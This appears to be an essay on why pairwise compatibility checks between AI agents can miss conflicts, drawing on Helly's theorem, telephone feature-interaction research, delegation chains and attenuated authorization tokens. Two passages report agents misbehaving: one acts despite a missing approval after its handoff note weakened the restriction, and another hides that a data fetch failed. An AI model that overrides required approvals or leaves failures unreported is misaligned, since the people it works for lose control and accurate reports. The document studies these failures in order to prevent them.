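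The same argument works if only some values are available, as when deliveries happen only on the hour. Amenta, De Loera and Soberón (2015) observe in their survey *Helly's Theorem* that checking pairs is enough for any set of available points on a line. This guarantee doesn't cover the delivery slots because the warehouse's agent accepts slots 1 and 3 but not the slot between them.

Helly's theorem extends the result to agents that bargain over several quantities at once. Each quantity is a dimension, and each agent accepts some region of the space. The regions must be convex, meaning that an agent that accepts two deals also accepts every deal on the straight line between them. In *d* dimensions, if every *d* + 1 regions have a point in common, then a single point lies in all of them. It is therefore enough to check every pair when there is one quantity and every triple when there are two.

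With two dimensions, three agents can conflict even when every pair is compatible. Suppose a project must divide its time between testing and writing. One agent wants at least 6 hours of testing, another wants at least 6 hours of writing, and a third allows at most 10 hours in total. Any two of these demands can be met together, but all three cannot, because the first two require 12 hours. Helly's theorem implies that if every agent cares only about these two quantities and accepts a convex region of them, checking every group of three is enough, however many agents there are.

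This is consistent with the shared total, where no fixed group size was enough, because every new agent there adds a new quantity, its own spending, and so adds a dimension. Three agents that each need 8 runs, together with a limit of 20, make four requirements in three dimensions. Any three of the requirements can hold together but all four cannot, and four is the size that Helly's theorem gives for three dimensions. Li and Shen use the same theorem for their limit on the size of minimal conflicts over one choice. The probabilities of *m* options must add up to 1, so only *m* − 1 of them can vary freely, and the largest minimal conflict has *m* members.

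For some shapes, it is enough to check smaller groups than Helly's theorem requires. If each agent sets a separate range for each quantity, every region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and checking pairs is enough in any number of dimensions. This works because the group can settle each quantity separately, as it would a price. Pairwise checks are therefore sufficient for the mobile-network agents that tolerate one unbroken range on every measurement.

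The guarantee for boxes requires that values can be combined freely. Suppose a seller offers only three deals: $10 for delivery on the 3rd, $20 for the 1st, or $30 for the 5th. The customer's agent will pay at most $20, the merchant's agent wants at least $20, and the warehouse's agent can deliver from the 3rd onwards. Each pair can agree on one of the deals, but no deal suits all three. If the seller could also offer delivery on the 3rd for $20, everyone could accept. Amenta and colleagues report that with a fixed menu of this kind, groups of up to 2*d* agents may need testing, where *d* is the number of quantities. That is four agents for price and date. For convex regions where every quantity must be a whole number, the limit is 2 to the power *d*, or eight agents for three quantities.

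Values such as "transparency" have no natural scale, so these results apply more to the prices, dates and spending limits on a card than to its list of values. They do have a useful consequence for lists of required and forbidden actions. If each agent decides every action separately, an action can cause a conflict only when one agent requires it and another forbids it, so pairwise checks find every such conflict. A conflict that appears only in a larger group can arise only when a rule links several items. The insurer's auditing agent, for example, objected to speed only when there were also no records, and the office budget linked three separate purchases. To tell whether pairwise checks are enough, one should therefore look for such rules, including any that appear on nobody's card.

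### From one agent to two, and from two to three

Some recent proofs show that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. These proofs concern the step from one agent to two, so they don't show that pairwise checks fail for larger groups.

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) call a property compositional if a system has it whenever each of its agents has it alone. They use two simple families of agents, senders and receivers, to show that safety is not compositional. Each sender sends one number and stops. Each receiver runs a dangerous program if it receives its own secret number, and otherwise stops. Alone, a sender is safe because it never runs anything, and a receiver is safe because it never receives a number. Together, they are unsafe exactly when the sender's number matches the receiver's secret number.

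We therefore can't use a list of approved agents to identify which pairs are safe. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four would have to be on the list. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 would both be approved, even though they are unsafe together.

This is a good argument for checking pairs. Running sender 1 with receiver 1 exposes the danger, whereas tests of single agents never would. For pairwise checks to miss the danger, the example needs a third agent. Suppose a receiver runs the dangerous program only after it has received both 1 and 2, each from a different sender. Every pair is then safe, but all three together are not. Franco and Gershenson allow for cases like this when they define a program that agents run in pieces, with several agents computing parts and one combining them. However, their worked example has only one part and one agent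 to complete it, so it again involves two agents.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result about capabilities. One agent has capability *u* and another has capability *v*. Neither can reach a forbidden goal alone, but anyone with both capabilities can. Spera stresses that "pairwise" models cannot represent this danger, but "pairwise" there describes diagrams in which each arrow runs from one capability to one other. A pairwise check of agents would find the problem, because it would combine the two agents' capabilities.

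The size of the group a tester must examine depends on how many capabilities the forbidden goal requires and how the agents divide them. In Spera's example of booking a trip, finding the best combined price requires the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. If a rule forbade using a personal profile in this way, and three agents each had one of these capabilities, no two could break the rule, but all three together could.

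Joint requirements are common in practice. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, from two public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier result. Most such steps are harmless, so this figure is not a rate of safety failures. A step that needs only two results also could not by itself create a conflict that pairwise checks miss.

Where capabilities simply accumulate, a program can also test the whole group quickly. It pools everything the agents can do, adds whatever that makes possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the pool never includes a forbidden goal, no smaller group can reach one either. For ten agents, one run would replace separate tests of all 1,013 groups of two or more, if someone has written down every rule about which capabilities unlock which others.

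## What a third participant can change: kinds and causes of feature interaction

Pooling capabilities works as a test for a whole group because each new agent only adds to the pool. Telephone features can also remove existing behavior. For example, call waiting lets its subscriber answer a second call, but it removes the busy tone the second caller would have heard, and another feature may depend on that tone. Telephone researchers have classified such side effects in several ways, and their examples help show which kinds of conflict can require three participants.

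### What the classifications sort by

The best-known collection of examples is Cameron and colleagues' benchmark, which the research company Bellcore published. It sorts 22 examples by how many users and pieces of network equipment they involve. A separate class covers clashes between customers' features and the network's own functions, such as billing. *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) lists the examples in each class.

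| Class | Number of examples | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one piece of equipment | 5 | Briefly pressing the hook can mean "answer the waiting call" or "start a three-way call" |
| One user, several pieces of equipment | 3 | The # key starts a new calling-card call, but voice mail also uses it as a command |
| Several users, one piece of equipment | 2 | A subscriber reaches a number on her own blocked list by ringing a line that forwards to it |
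| Several users, several pieces of equipment | 8 | Alice wants an automatic callback when Bob's line is free, but his call waiting means she never gets the busy tone that would let her ask for one |
| Customers' features and network functions | 4 | A hotel's billing system can't detect whether anyone answered, so it charges for calls that merely rang for a long time |

Cameron and colleagues also sort the examples by cause, because problems with the same cause may have the same solution. The three broad causes are broken assumptions, limits on what the network can support, and problems that come with any distributed system, in which several machines act at once. Bredereke lists the twelve narrower causes under these headings in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*. For example, a telephone's small set of signals is a network limit, while races between machines and competition for a scarce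 resource are problems of distributed systems.

Zave gives a list of eight common causes, which partly overlaps with Bellcore's:

- a feature makes an exception to a more general one
- people with conflicting goals use their features to pursue them
- several features treat the same condition, such as a busy line
- one feature fills a role that another feature refers to
- many parties use a protocol designed for two
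- the technology changes after developers have made assumptions about it
- features compete for a shared resource
- one signal has several meanings

Of these causes, conflicting goals are the closest to a clash of values. One telephone feature shows the caller's number to the person who answers, and another lets callers hide their numbers. Comparing alignment cards could catch this kind of conflict, since one agent would value disclosure and the other privacy. The remaining causes can produce problems even between people who want the same thing. Zave expected internet telephony to relieve only one of the causes, the shortage of signals.

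Ohta and Cristian (1998), in *Formal Definitions of Feature Interactions in Telecommunications Software*, mathematically define seven types of interaction that can occur when a network runs independently specified services in parallel. In related work reviewed by Calder and colleagues, Yoneda and Ohta look for abnormal states that appear when features run together and normal states that disappear. Such criteria identify the symptom of an interaction without explaining why it arose. For example, the disappearance of the busy state would reveal Alice's callback problem, but not whether a careless assumption or a deliberate design choice caused it.

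Calder and colleagues also report a classification of interactions by location, developed for networks that let outside firms build services through programming interfaces. An interaction can occur between features inside the core network, between a core feature and a function offered through the interfaces, between two of those functions, or between outside firms' services. All the interactions known by 2002 belonged to the core network, and the new design added the other three locations. By analogy, two companies' agents that use the same booking tool would be outside services, but a conflict could also arise between one agent's request and the tool, and comparing only the two agents would miss it.

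### A telephone example for each main cause

To make a three-way call, a subscriber has to put one person on hold before adding another, but 911, the American emergency service, doesn't let anyone put its operator on hold. Bredereke's *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* quotes the benchmark's example of a caller who wants to connect a distressed friend to the operator. The three-way call works if she rings the friend first, but not if she rings 911 first. A pairwise check that tried only the first order would find no conflict between the two features.

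An assumption can also fail after holding for a long time. In *What is a Feature Interaction?*, Thüm (2026) describes a case from his own phone in 2012. He had carefully tested a baby-monitor app and used it for months with Skype installed on the same phone. Then Skype updated itself, and the phone began asking whether to make calls via Skype. With the phone left beside a cot, nobody would be there to answer. The baby-monitor app had not changed, but Skype had, so his earlier tests no longer applied.

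The benchmark's example of a contested resource is a bridge, the equipment that lets one line handle two calls. Au and Atlee explain that the exchange allocates one bridge to each line, and that both call waiting and three-way calling need it. If Alice is talking to Bob and uses call waiting to answer Carol, the bridge is in use and she can't start a three-way call. Of the 15 benchmark interactions their method covers, they class only this one as a contest over resources.

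Telephones also have very few signals. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) lists four meanings of a brief press on the hook: get a dial tone for a new call, add a party, switch to the held call, or drop the last party added. The network usually avoids the ambiguity by turning off one of the conflicting features, so a subscriber who has paid for both loses one during the call.

Users can still be surprised when features are ranked by priority. Bredereke discusses a case in which Alice presses the hook to start a three-way call just after a new call has reached the exchange, but before she hears the tone announcing it. If call waiting takes priority, she expects a dial tone but is connected to a stranger. The exchange has followed its rule, but Alice could not have known that the meaning of her signal had just changed.

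In one of Zave's examples, a protocol designed for two parties fails when a third is added. In an ordinary call, the caller hears ringing before anyone starts to talk. But Carol is already talking to Bob when she uses three-way calling to ring Alice, so the ringing signal arrives during a conversation, and another part of the system discards it as an error. Carol hears nothing, concludes that the feature is broken and gives up.

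The benchmark's timing example involves two features that help people return calls. Alice rings Bob while his line is busy and asks for an automatic callback. When Bob hangs up, the exchange alerts Alice, but Bob has just asked his phone to return the last call. Each phone calls the other and gets a busy signal. If both people try again at the same moment, the calls fail again, even though neither person is talking to anyone else. Au and Atlee's method could not detect this race because their descriptions of the features contain no exact times.

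### How a third feature can undo an earlier result

In logic, a system of reasoning is monotonic if new information never cancels an old conclusion. For features, monotonicity would mean that adding one never invalidates what engineers have established about the others. Pairwise results would then stay valid as a system grew, but they could still miss conflicts in groups of three or more.

Bredereke explains why telephone features do not have this property. Engineers can extend a specification in two fairly safe ways. They can allow an additional event, which leaves everything that was possible before still possible, or they can add a restriction, which creates no new harmful possibilities. Call forwarding preserves neither guarantee because it makes both changes at once. The exchange stops connecting callers to the number they dialled and connects them to a different one instead.

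This affects a pairwise check as follows:

1. A tester runs features A and B together on the basic service and finds no conflict. The result depends on how the basic service behaves, for example on callers hearing a tone when a line is busy.
2. Engineers add feature C, which replaces some of that behaviour.
3. A and B now run on a changed service, on which nobody has tested them together.
4. Testing A with C, and then B with C, does cover the changed service, but A or B is missing each time.

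The original pass was correct for the service tested, but it may no longer apply if C changed anything that A and B rely on together. Calder and colleagues call the addition of features "fundamentally non-monotonic" and credit Velthuijsen with first raising the problem. Most researchers kept their monotonic methods and added special techniques to handle it.

#### A third feature that creates a conflict

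Bredereke describes how a third feature, a limit on database look-ups, can make two others conflict. Some exchanges limit how many times a single call may consult a central database, to prevent endless loops. Call screening uses one look-up to fetch the subscriber's list of blocked numbers. Area number calling uses another to translate a company's general number, such as a pizza chain's, into the number of the nearest branch. If the limit is one look-up per call, a subscriber with call screening can't reach the branch through the general number.

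Bredereke raises the possibility of allowing one more look-up, but follows it with two question marks. The doubt is justified, because a third feature can bring the conflict back. With a limit of two, screening and area number calling work together. If a third feature also uses a look-up on every call, perhaps to check an authorisation code, it works with either of them, since each pair needs only two look-ups. But when all three apply to the same call, the new feature leaves only one look-up for the other two, and the original conflict between screening and pizza orders returns.

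This is a three-way conflict, because any two of the features fit within the limit. An engineer who investigated the failed order could easily misdiagnose it, because they would find screening and area number calling competing for the last look-up and might conclude that the tester who passed that pair had made a mistake.

#### A third feature that hides one

Under Zave's priority scheme for busy lines, in which the highest-ranking treatment applies, a third feature can instead hide a conflict between two others. Suppose that engineers have mistakenly given call waiting and call forwarding the same rank. When a second call arrives, the exchange has no rule for choosing between them. If the subscriber also has voice mail with a higher rank, voice mail takes every such call, and the mistake appears only when the subscriber turns voice mail off. Zave holds that subscribers should be able to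 turn features like this off at any time.

An extra caller can hide a conflict too. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989) recommends checking a new service against existing features one by one, and uses automatic callback as an example. If Bob has call waiting, Alice can request a callback from his busy line only if someone else is already waiting. This is probably because call waiting can handle only one extra caller, so the next one hears the busy tone that callback needs. The features are the same in both cases, but a tester who left out the waiting caller would report a conflict that disappears when that caller is added.

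Three features may work together even though two of them clash when the third is absent, because a feature with priority can stop another from acting at all. These hidden conflicts are an exception to the rule that one incompatible pair is enough to reject a group. The rule held for the delivery slots because each agent could only remove options.

A team of agents could behave the same way if a supervising agent settled every dispute between two of the others. The team might run for months without trouble until someone removed the supervisor and the conflict surfaced. The owners would therefore need to repeat their checks when an agent leaves as well as when one joins.

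### The same causes among AI agents

Calder and colleagues expected feature interactions wherever independently developed software components have to work together, and named web services and networked household appliances as likely examples. Their argument supports a general comparison with AI agents, but it predates agents built on language models. Of the agent cases in the table below, only the shared budget has experimental support, from the teams that overspent in Heng's study. The other cases are analogies to the telephone examples. The answers about alignment cards are inferences from the fields in mnemom's sample card.

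| Cause | Closest case among agents | Could two alignment cards reveal it? | Can it require three participants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken assumptions | One agent drafts messages on the assumption that a person will read them first, and another sends them automatically | Partly. A card can list automatic sending as a permitted action, but it has no field for the drafting agent's assumption | Yes, if only two other agents together can break the assumption |
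| Contested resources | Several agents spend from one budget | Not if the conflict needs three agents. Individual limits on the cards could prevent it | Yes, if the budget covers any two purchases but not all three |
| Overloaded signals | "Approved" means legal approval to one agent and budget approval to another | No. The card does not define the messages that an agent sends | Usually two are enough, but a shortage of signals can involve three |
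| Two-party protocols used by many parties | Two agents give a third the same task, and one cancels it while the other still needs the result | No. The card does not cover how an agent handles several partners at once | Yes. Each sender can work with the receiver alone |
| Distributed timing | Agents reserve shared files and then wait for one another | No. The card does not record the order in which an agent acts | Yes, although two agents can also race each other |

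The insurer's auditing agent shows how breaking an assumption can require three participants, since only the other two agents together could stop it from doing its job.

If developers have fixed the meanings of overloaded signals in advance, a clash arises between two features that use the same signal, and testing that pair can find it. If engineers are free to assign the signals, a clash can require three features. According to Bredereke, Bell resolved the clash over the # key by adding a new signal, holding the key for at least two seconds. A short press and a long press can serve any two features that each need their own signal. But if three such features are active on one call, two of them must share, because separating one pair uses up the spare signal that another pair would need.

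In the cancelled task, the receiver treats a cancellation as final because its developer expected one client at a time. Either sender would work correctly in a test with the receiver, since a sender may cancel its own task. Testing the two senders without the receiver would also miss the failure, because neither has a task to cancel. The failure requires all three agents, even if the senders have identical values and are willing to coordinate. A developer could fix it by having the receiver record which senders still need the result.

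Three agents can also block each other in a way that no two of them can. Suppose an office has a price file, a stock file and an order file. The first agent reserves the price file and then the stock file, the second reserves the stock file and then the order file, and the third reserves the order file and then the price file. Each agent releases its files only after it has obtained both. If all three make their first reservation at the same moment, each waits for a file that another holds, and none can finish.

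Without the third agent, the second can always obtain the order file, finish its work and release the stock file, which lets the first agent finish too. The same is true whichever agent is absent, so every pairwise test passes, even those that try every possible timing. With all three present, the office may work for weeks before their reservations happen to coincide. Requiring every agent to reserve files in the same order would prevent the problem, because the agents could no longer wait in a circle. The whole office must share this rule of conduct, and agents with identical values could still break it if their developers chose different orders.

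### Whether the classifications count features

Whether pairwise checks can find a conflict depends on how many features the conflict needs. The benchmark's classes are based on the numbers of users and pieces of equipment, Zave lists causes, and Calder and colleagues report four locations in the network where interactions occur. None of these classifications shows whether testing pairs would be enough.

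In Bredereke's summary, none of the 22 labels on the benchmark's examples names three features or services. Twenty name two, and the remaining labels are "Hotel" and "Billing". This is only weak evidence that three-way conflicts are rare, because the authors chose the examples to illustrate a range of causes, and people who look for conflicts two features at a time will mostly find conflicts between two.

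Griffeth's figures have a similar limitation. She examined eight common features and found 37 specified interactions, spread across 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Interactions between two features were therefore normal, at least among popular ones. But eight features also form 56 groups of three, and a count by pair can't show how many of those groups would produce an interaction that doesn't appear in any pair.

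One benchmark example looks at first like a three-way conflict because three subscriptions play a part in it: Alice has call waiting and three-way calling, and Bob has call waiting. While Alice is talking to Bob, Carol calls, and Alice puts Bob on hold to answer. Alice then uses three-way calling to ring Bob again and add him to the conversation, and he answers with call waiting. If Bob hangs up, Alice and Carol should be left talking. But Bob's call waiting still has Alice on hold from the earlier call, so his phone should ring to reconnect him.

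Another example in the benchmark produces the same uncertainty without three-way calling. Alice puts Bob on hold to speak to Carol, and Bob uses his own call waiting to speak to Dave, which puts Alice on hold as well. When Bob hangs up on Dave, it is unclear whether Bob's phone should ring or go idle. The example involves four people but only two subscriptions to one feature. If the requirement is that hanging up must have one clear result, two subscriptions to call waiting are enough to violate it.

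Apel and colleagues define the order of an interaction as the size of the smallest set of features that triggers it, minus one. A conflict between two features therefore has order one, and a three-way conflict has order two. The three subscriptions in the example are not a minimal set, so they do not form an interaction of order two. The order also depends on what engineers require of the system, because Apel and colleagues define an interaction as a violation of a specification. For example, a group of features may satisfy the requirement that calls connect but violate the requirement that they connect within five seconds.

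To keep their model simple, Apel and colleagues leave out interactions that occur only when one feature is on and another is off. The clash between call waiting and call forwarding, which voice mail conceals, is one of these. Its order is one because it involves two features, but the order does not show that the clash depends on voice mail being off. A tester who checked only the three features together would miss it, and would have to test the pair without voice mail to find it.

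## Delegation chains: conflicts between agents that never checked each other

A tester who knows which features share a telephone line can at least list the pairs to test. The list is harder to make when a call passes over several lines, because the conflicting features may belong to people who don't know each other's settings. Agents that pass work along a chain have the same problem.

### Following a forwarded call

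In the earlier example of screening and forwarding, Alice's line blocks calls to Carol, and Bob's line forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is busy, her screening feature checks only the number she dialed, so it lets the call through. Bob's forwarding feature then redirects the call to Carol. Carol's phone rings unless the exchange checks the new number against Alice's list and stops the call, in which case Bob's forwarding fails. The call involves three people but only two features, so a pairwise check of the features can still find the conflict.

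Lennox and Schulzrinne, in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, expected this problem to be worse on the internet than on the traditional telephone network. Internet addresses are easy to get and forwarding is easy to set up, so a caller can get round a block by having an unblocked address forward to the blocked one. The screening and the forwarding may also run on equipment owned by different organisations, which may be unaware of each other or even be competitors, and so have little reason to resolve the conflict.

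Forwarding can also defeat a block set by the person receiving the call. In one of Zave's examples, Carol blocks calls from Alice, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. Bob's forwarding feature labels each forwarded call with his address, on the grounds that he is responsible for that leg. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarded call shows Bob's address, so Carol's blocking feature lets it through. If Carol misses the call and uses a call-return feature, her phone calls Bob's number, and his forwarding sends the call back to her.

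### Why compatibility does not carry over

Suppose a customer's agent asks a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip, and the agency's agent passes the hotel booking to a broker's agent. This is a delegation chain, in which one agent passes a task to a second and the second passes all or part of it to a third. The customer's agent lists reselling personal data as something it won't accept in a partner. The broker's agent states on its card that it resells data, while the agency's agent doesn't mention the subject on its own card.

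The customer's agent compares cards with the agency's agent and finds no conflict. The agency's agent compares cards with the broker's agent and finds none either. The customer's agent and the broker's agent would fail the same check, but they never compare cards.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Is taller than" is transitive, but "lives next door to" is not. Compatibility is not transitive either, because A and B can pass a check for different reasons than B and C do. The agency's agent is an extreme case. It has no objections and would pass with almost any agent, so its passes reveal very little about whether its partners are compatible with each other.

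If two agents each agree exactly with a middle agent, they also agree with each other, but only on items where the middle agent has a position. The agency's agent has no position on data resale.

A chain of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, so checking only the links leaves (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 pairs unchecked. That is one of the three pairs in a chain of three agents, six of the ten pairs in a chain of five, and 36 of the 45 in a chain of ten.

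Checking every pair would expose the clash between the customer's agent and the broker's agent, but not a three-way conflict. It could also reject chains that would work, since the broker can't resell the customer's data if the agency's agent sends the broker only the dates and room type. The comparison should therefore cover the part of the task that the third agent will receive.

The customer's agent may be unable to run the missing check because it doesn't know that the broker's agent exists. Under A2A, it receives only what the agency's agent chooses to return. The agency's agent might pick a broker after accepting the job, perhaps based on that day's price, and pick a different one next time. The agency might also treat its suppliers as a trade secret. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that interactions between organisations' agents can fail in ways that no single organisation's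 controls can address.

The broker's agent, in turn, doesn't know whether the request it receives stays within what the first agent allowed. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) point out in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* that the last agent in a chain can confirm who sent it a request without learning whether the request stays within those limits.

One remedy is for the agency's agent to add the customer's objections to its own for the length of the job, then compare the combined list with the broker's card. This check would detect the conflict without the customer's agent needing to know about the broker. If every agent did this, objections would pass down the whole chain, as long as each agent relayed them accurately.

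### Three phones in a loop

Some chains fail even though every pair of phones passed a test. Suppose Alice forwards all her calls to Bob, Bob forwards his to Carol, and Carol forwards hers to Alice.

| Forwarding switched on | Longest route a call can take | Where it rings |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's and Bob's | Alice, Bob, Carol | Carol's phone |
| Bob's and Carol's | Bob, Carol, Alice | Alice's phone |
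| Carol's and Alice's | Carol, Alice, Bob | Bob's phone |
| All three | Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice and so on | Nowhere |

The three people's forwarding settings have a three-way conflict, because any two of them deliver the call but all three together forward it endlessly.

However, a tester who pairs types of feature would need only two phones to find the problem. Testing forwarding against forwarding, with any choice of numbers, includes the case where Alice forwards to Bob and Bob forwards to Alice. That call also loops, and an engineer who sees it will know to guard against loops of any length. So whether pairwise checks are enough depends on what the tester pairs. Comparing two agents' cards is like testing Alice's settings with Bob's, and misses the longer loop. Asking whether any agent that delegates can safely work with another that delegates is like testing the feature types, but this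 test will also flag many chains that contain no loop.

A long chain of events can also make a conflict seem to involve more rules than it does. Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini's *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection* describes a metro train with three rules. Smoke sets off the fire alarm, the alarm applies the emergency brake if the train is moving, and the emergency brake must be disabled when the train is in a tunnel. All three rules apply when smoke appears in a tunnel, but only the two brake rules conflict, and a tester can find that conflict by starting with the alarm already on.

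Fantechi and colleagues prove that checking pairs is always enough to find conflicts among rules of this kind, if a conflict means that all the rules concerned can act in the same state and the order in which they act matters. The proof doesn't cover the telephone loop, because a call is at only one phone at a time and so no two of the forwarding rules can act on it in the same state.

Telephone systems can stop forwarding loops without checking everyone's settings in advance. Avaya's *Interactions for Chained Call Forwarding* (2012), a guide to office telephone equipment, describes a call that passes from station A to B, then to C and D. If D answers and transfers the call back to A, the system detects that the call has already visited A and lets it ring there. This prevents an endless loop, although the phone may go unanswered. The system also limits the number of hops. But forwarding chains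 work only while the call stays on the local switch. A task that moves between companies has no shared switch to record its path, so the task would have to carry that record itself.

A fixed rule about how far to forward will sometimes be wrong. In Zave's example, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. A call to Alice should go on to Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk. But with the same settings, the call should stop at Bob's office if Bob is on holiday and Alice has borrowed it, because forwarding the call again would send it to Bob's secretary, Carol, instead of Alice. Similarly, a customer who hires an agency's agent may want that particular agent, or may not care who does the work.

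### Restrictions lost on the way

A chain can fail even when everyone's wishes are compatible, unlike an unchecked pair or a loop, where the settings cannot all work together. In another of Zave's examples, Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings because the system doesn't apply Do Not Disturb to forwarded calls. Neither Alice nor Bob wanted to disturb Carol.

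In a chain of agents, the restriction often starts with whoever makes the request. Suppose the customer asks for a refundable booking at a hotel near the station. The agency's agent shortens this to "book a hotel near the station", and the broker's agent reserves the cheapest room, which is non-refundable. The broker's agent would have respected the condition if it had received it. Checking all the pairs would not help, since even the customer's agent and the broker's agent are compatible.

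*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes the term *constraint drift* for such losses. A restriction drifts when it stops governing what agents do, even if it still appears in a prompt or summary. Each agent can still look compliant on its own.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in 1,296 trials with six model configurations. In every trial, a reviewer with the full record correctly identified a step that had to happen before work could go ahead, such as getting a missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff note, and a separate model call chose an action based on the note without seeing the full policy.

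In one case, the reviewer found that nobody had approved sending a summary to a vendor. The note described the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The last agent acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. Searching the note for the word "approval" would have missed the problem, because the word was still there.

| How the note passed on the restriction | Notes that weakened or lost it | Trials with a forbidden action |
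|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened it but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it over several simulated hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Leaving the approval to a later agent weakened fewer of the restrictions in the notes than repeated summarising did, but it led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. Counting only forbidden actions would therefore miss many of the weakened restrictions, which could lead to forbidden actions later if another agent used the same note.

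Sun and colleagues also tried to repair 64 notes by restoring four details: that work must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do meanwhile. This reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop was just as effective, while adding only the missing requirement left the rate at 73.4%. Telling the last agent to check for authorisation cut the rate to 1.6% but left the notes as misleading as before.

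These percentages probably overstate what would happen in an ordinary chain. The last agent had instructions to treat the note as authoritative and not to let caveats alone stop it. The tasks were invented, and a single model response simulated all of the "several hops", so the 97.2% does not measure what happens when separate agents pass a message along.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) did use separate hops and found far less loss. Each agent had to pass on a whole message containing twelve facts, including deadlines and prohibitions. After six hops, a strong model had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format tested. When told to convey everything and copy names and numbers exactly, it kept every fact. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61.2% to 81.7%, depending on the format.

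The two results are compatible because the agents had different jobs. Zeng's agents had to reproduce a message, whereas the notes in the other experiment recast a finding as a plan or summary. An agent that delegates usually has to recast its task somewhat because it passes on only part of it. It therefore makes sense to let the agent rewrite the task but require it to copy the restrictions word for word.

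Giving restrictions their own labelled place may help weaker models. When the small model used a fixed form with a separate entry for prohibitions, it lost 4.7 percentage points between the first hop and the sixth, compared with 21.8 for free prose. But the small model had difficulty filling in the form, and had already lost a fifth of the facts at the first hop. Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one at the third hop, the wrong name remained at the sixth in 83% to 100% of chains.

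A common formula estimates losses over longer chains. If each hop preserves the customer's intention with probability 1 − *ε*, the share lost after *k* hops is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*. With a 3% loss at each hop, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a total loss of about 14% after five hops and 26% after ten. These figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes that every hop is equally risky. Zeng's strong model had most of its loss when it first reformatted the message and very little afterwards, so the formula would exaggerate the loss in that case.

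Information can also get lost on its way back to the agent that delegated the task. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a lead agent asks another to fetch figures from the World Bank's website. The second agent can't open the page because of the site's policy on automated visitors, but it doesn't tell the lead agent, which keeps sending requests that fail for the same reason.

### What delegation credentials carry

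Several recent designs attach a signed record to a task, so that restrictions don't depend on each agent's wording. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) sets out the basic requirement that a service at the end of a chain must be able to verify the whole path back to the user, and that each step must be able to narrow the permissions it passes on. Security engineers call this narrowing "attenuation".

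For the hotel booking, it could work like this:

1. The customer signs a token that lets the agency's agent book travel for up to $500.
2. The agency's agent derives a second token for the broker's agent, which covers only hotels and has a limit of $200.
3. The hotel's booking system checks the signatures on both tokens, and checks that the second allows nothing that the first does not.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) expresses the rule as *S*(*pᵢ*) = *S*(*pᵢ*₋₁) ⊓ *S*_role(*pᵢ*). An agent's scope, *S*(*pᵢ*), contains only what the previous agent's scope and its own role both allow. The surrounding infrastructure calculates the scope, so an agent cannot widen its own authority.

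Many of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, Internet Engineering Task Force working documents that expire within six months unless renewed. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) lets each holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer, up to a maximum depth. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) has the service check that no hop has more authority than the one before. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) adds a requirement that every chain start with a person or organisation.

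Other proposals carry different information. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) records each hop so that an auditor can trace it, although that version of the draft expired in September. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) includes "floor conditions", which each agent may tighten but not relax. Among the research designs, *AgentCap* (2026) requires an explicit rule about which types of agent may delegate to which.

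| What the design carries or checks | Agents never compared | Loop | Lost restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing permissions (Niyikiza, Asor, Singla) | Limits what the unknown agent can do, but doesn't compare values | A depth limit stops it, as in Niyikiza's and Singla's drafts | Preserves limits written into the token |
| Record of each hop (Liu and colleagues) | Shows which agents took part | A record alone doesn't stop it, but could reveal it | Doesn't restore the missing words |
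| Conditions that nobody may relax (Hassan) | Helps only if a condition covers the clash | Stops when the chain expires | Preserves the listed conditions |
| Rules about types of agent (*AgentCap*) | Can exclude a type in advance | A depth limit stops it | Preserves limits written into the token |

Narrowing authority alone does not end a loop. The rule usually allows the next agent equal or lesser authority, so three agents could pass a task around indefinitely with the same permissions. The system also needs a depth limit, which will stop some useful long chains.

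None of these designs compares the values of the first and third agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a stronger option, group delegation, which is valid only when several parties approve. A customer who wants to know who will handle the booking could be one of those parties and insist on seeing the broker's card before approving. This would slow the chain down and require the agency to reveal its supplier.

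A credential can also make a conflict harmless without resolving it. If Alice's call carried a signed condition that it must never reach Carol, the exchange would stop the call at Bob's line. Alice's screening would work, but Bob's forwarding would still fail.

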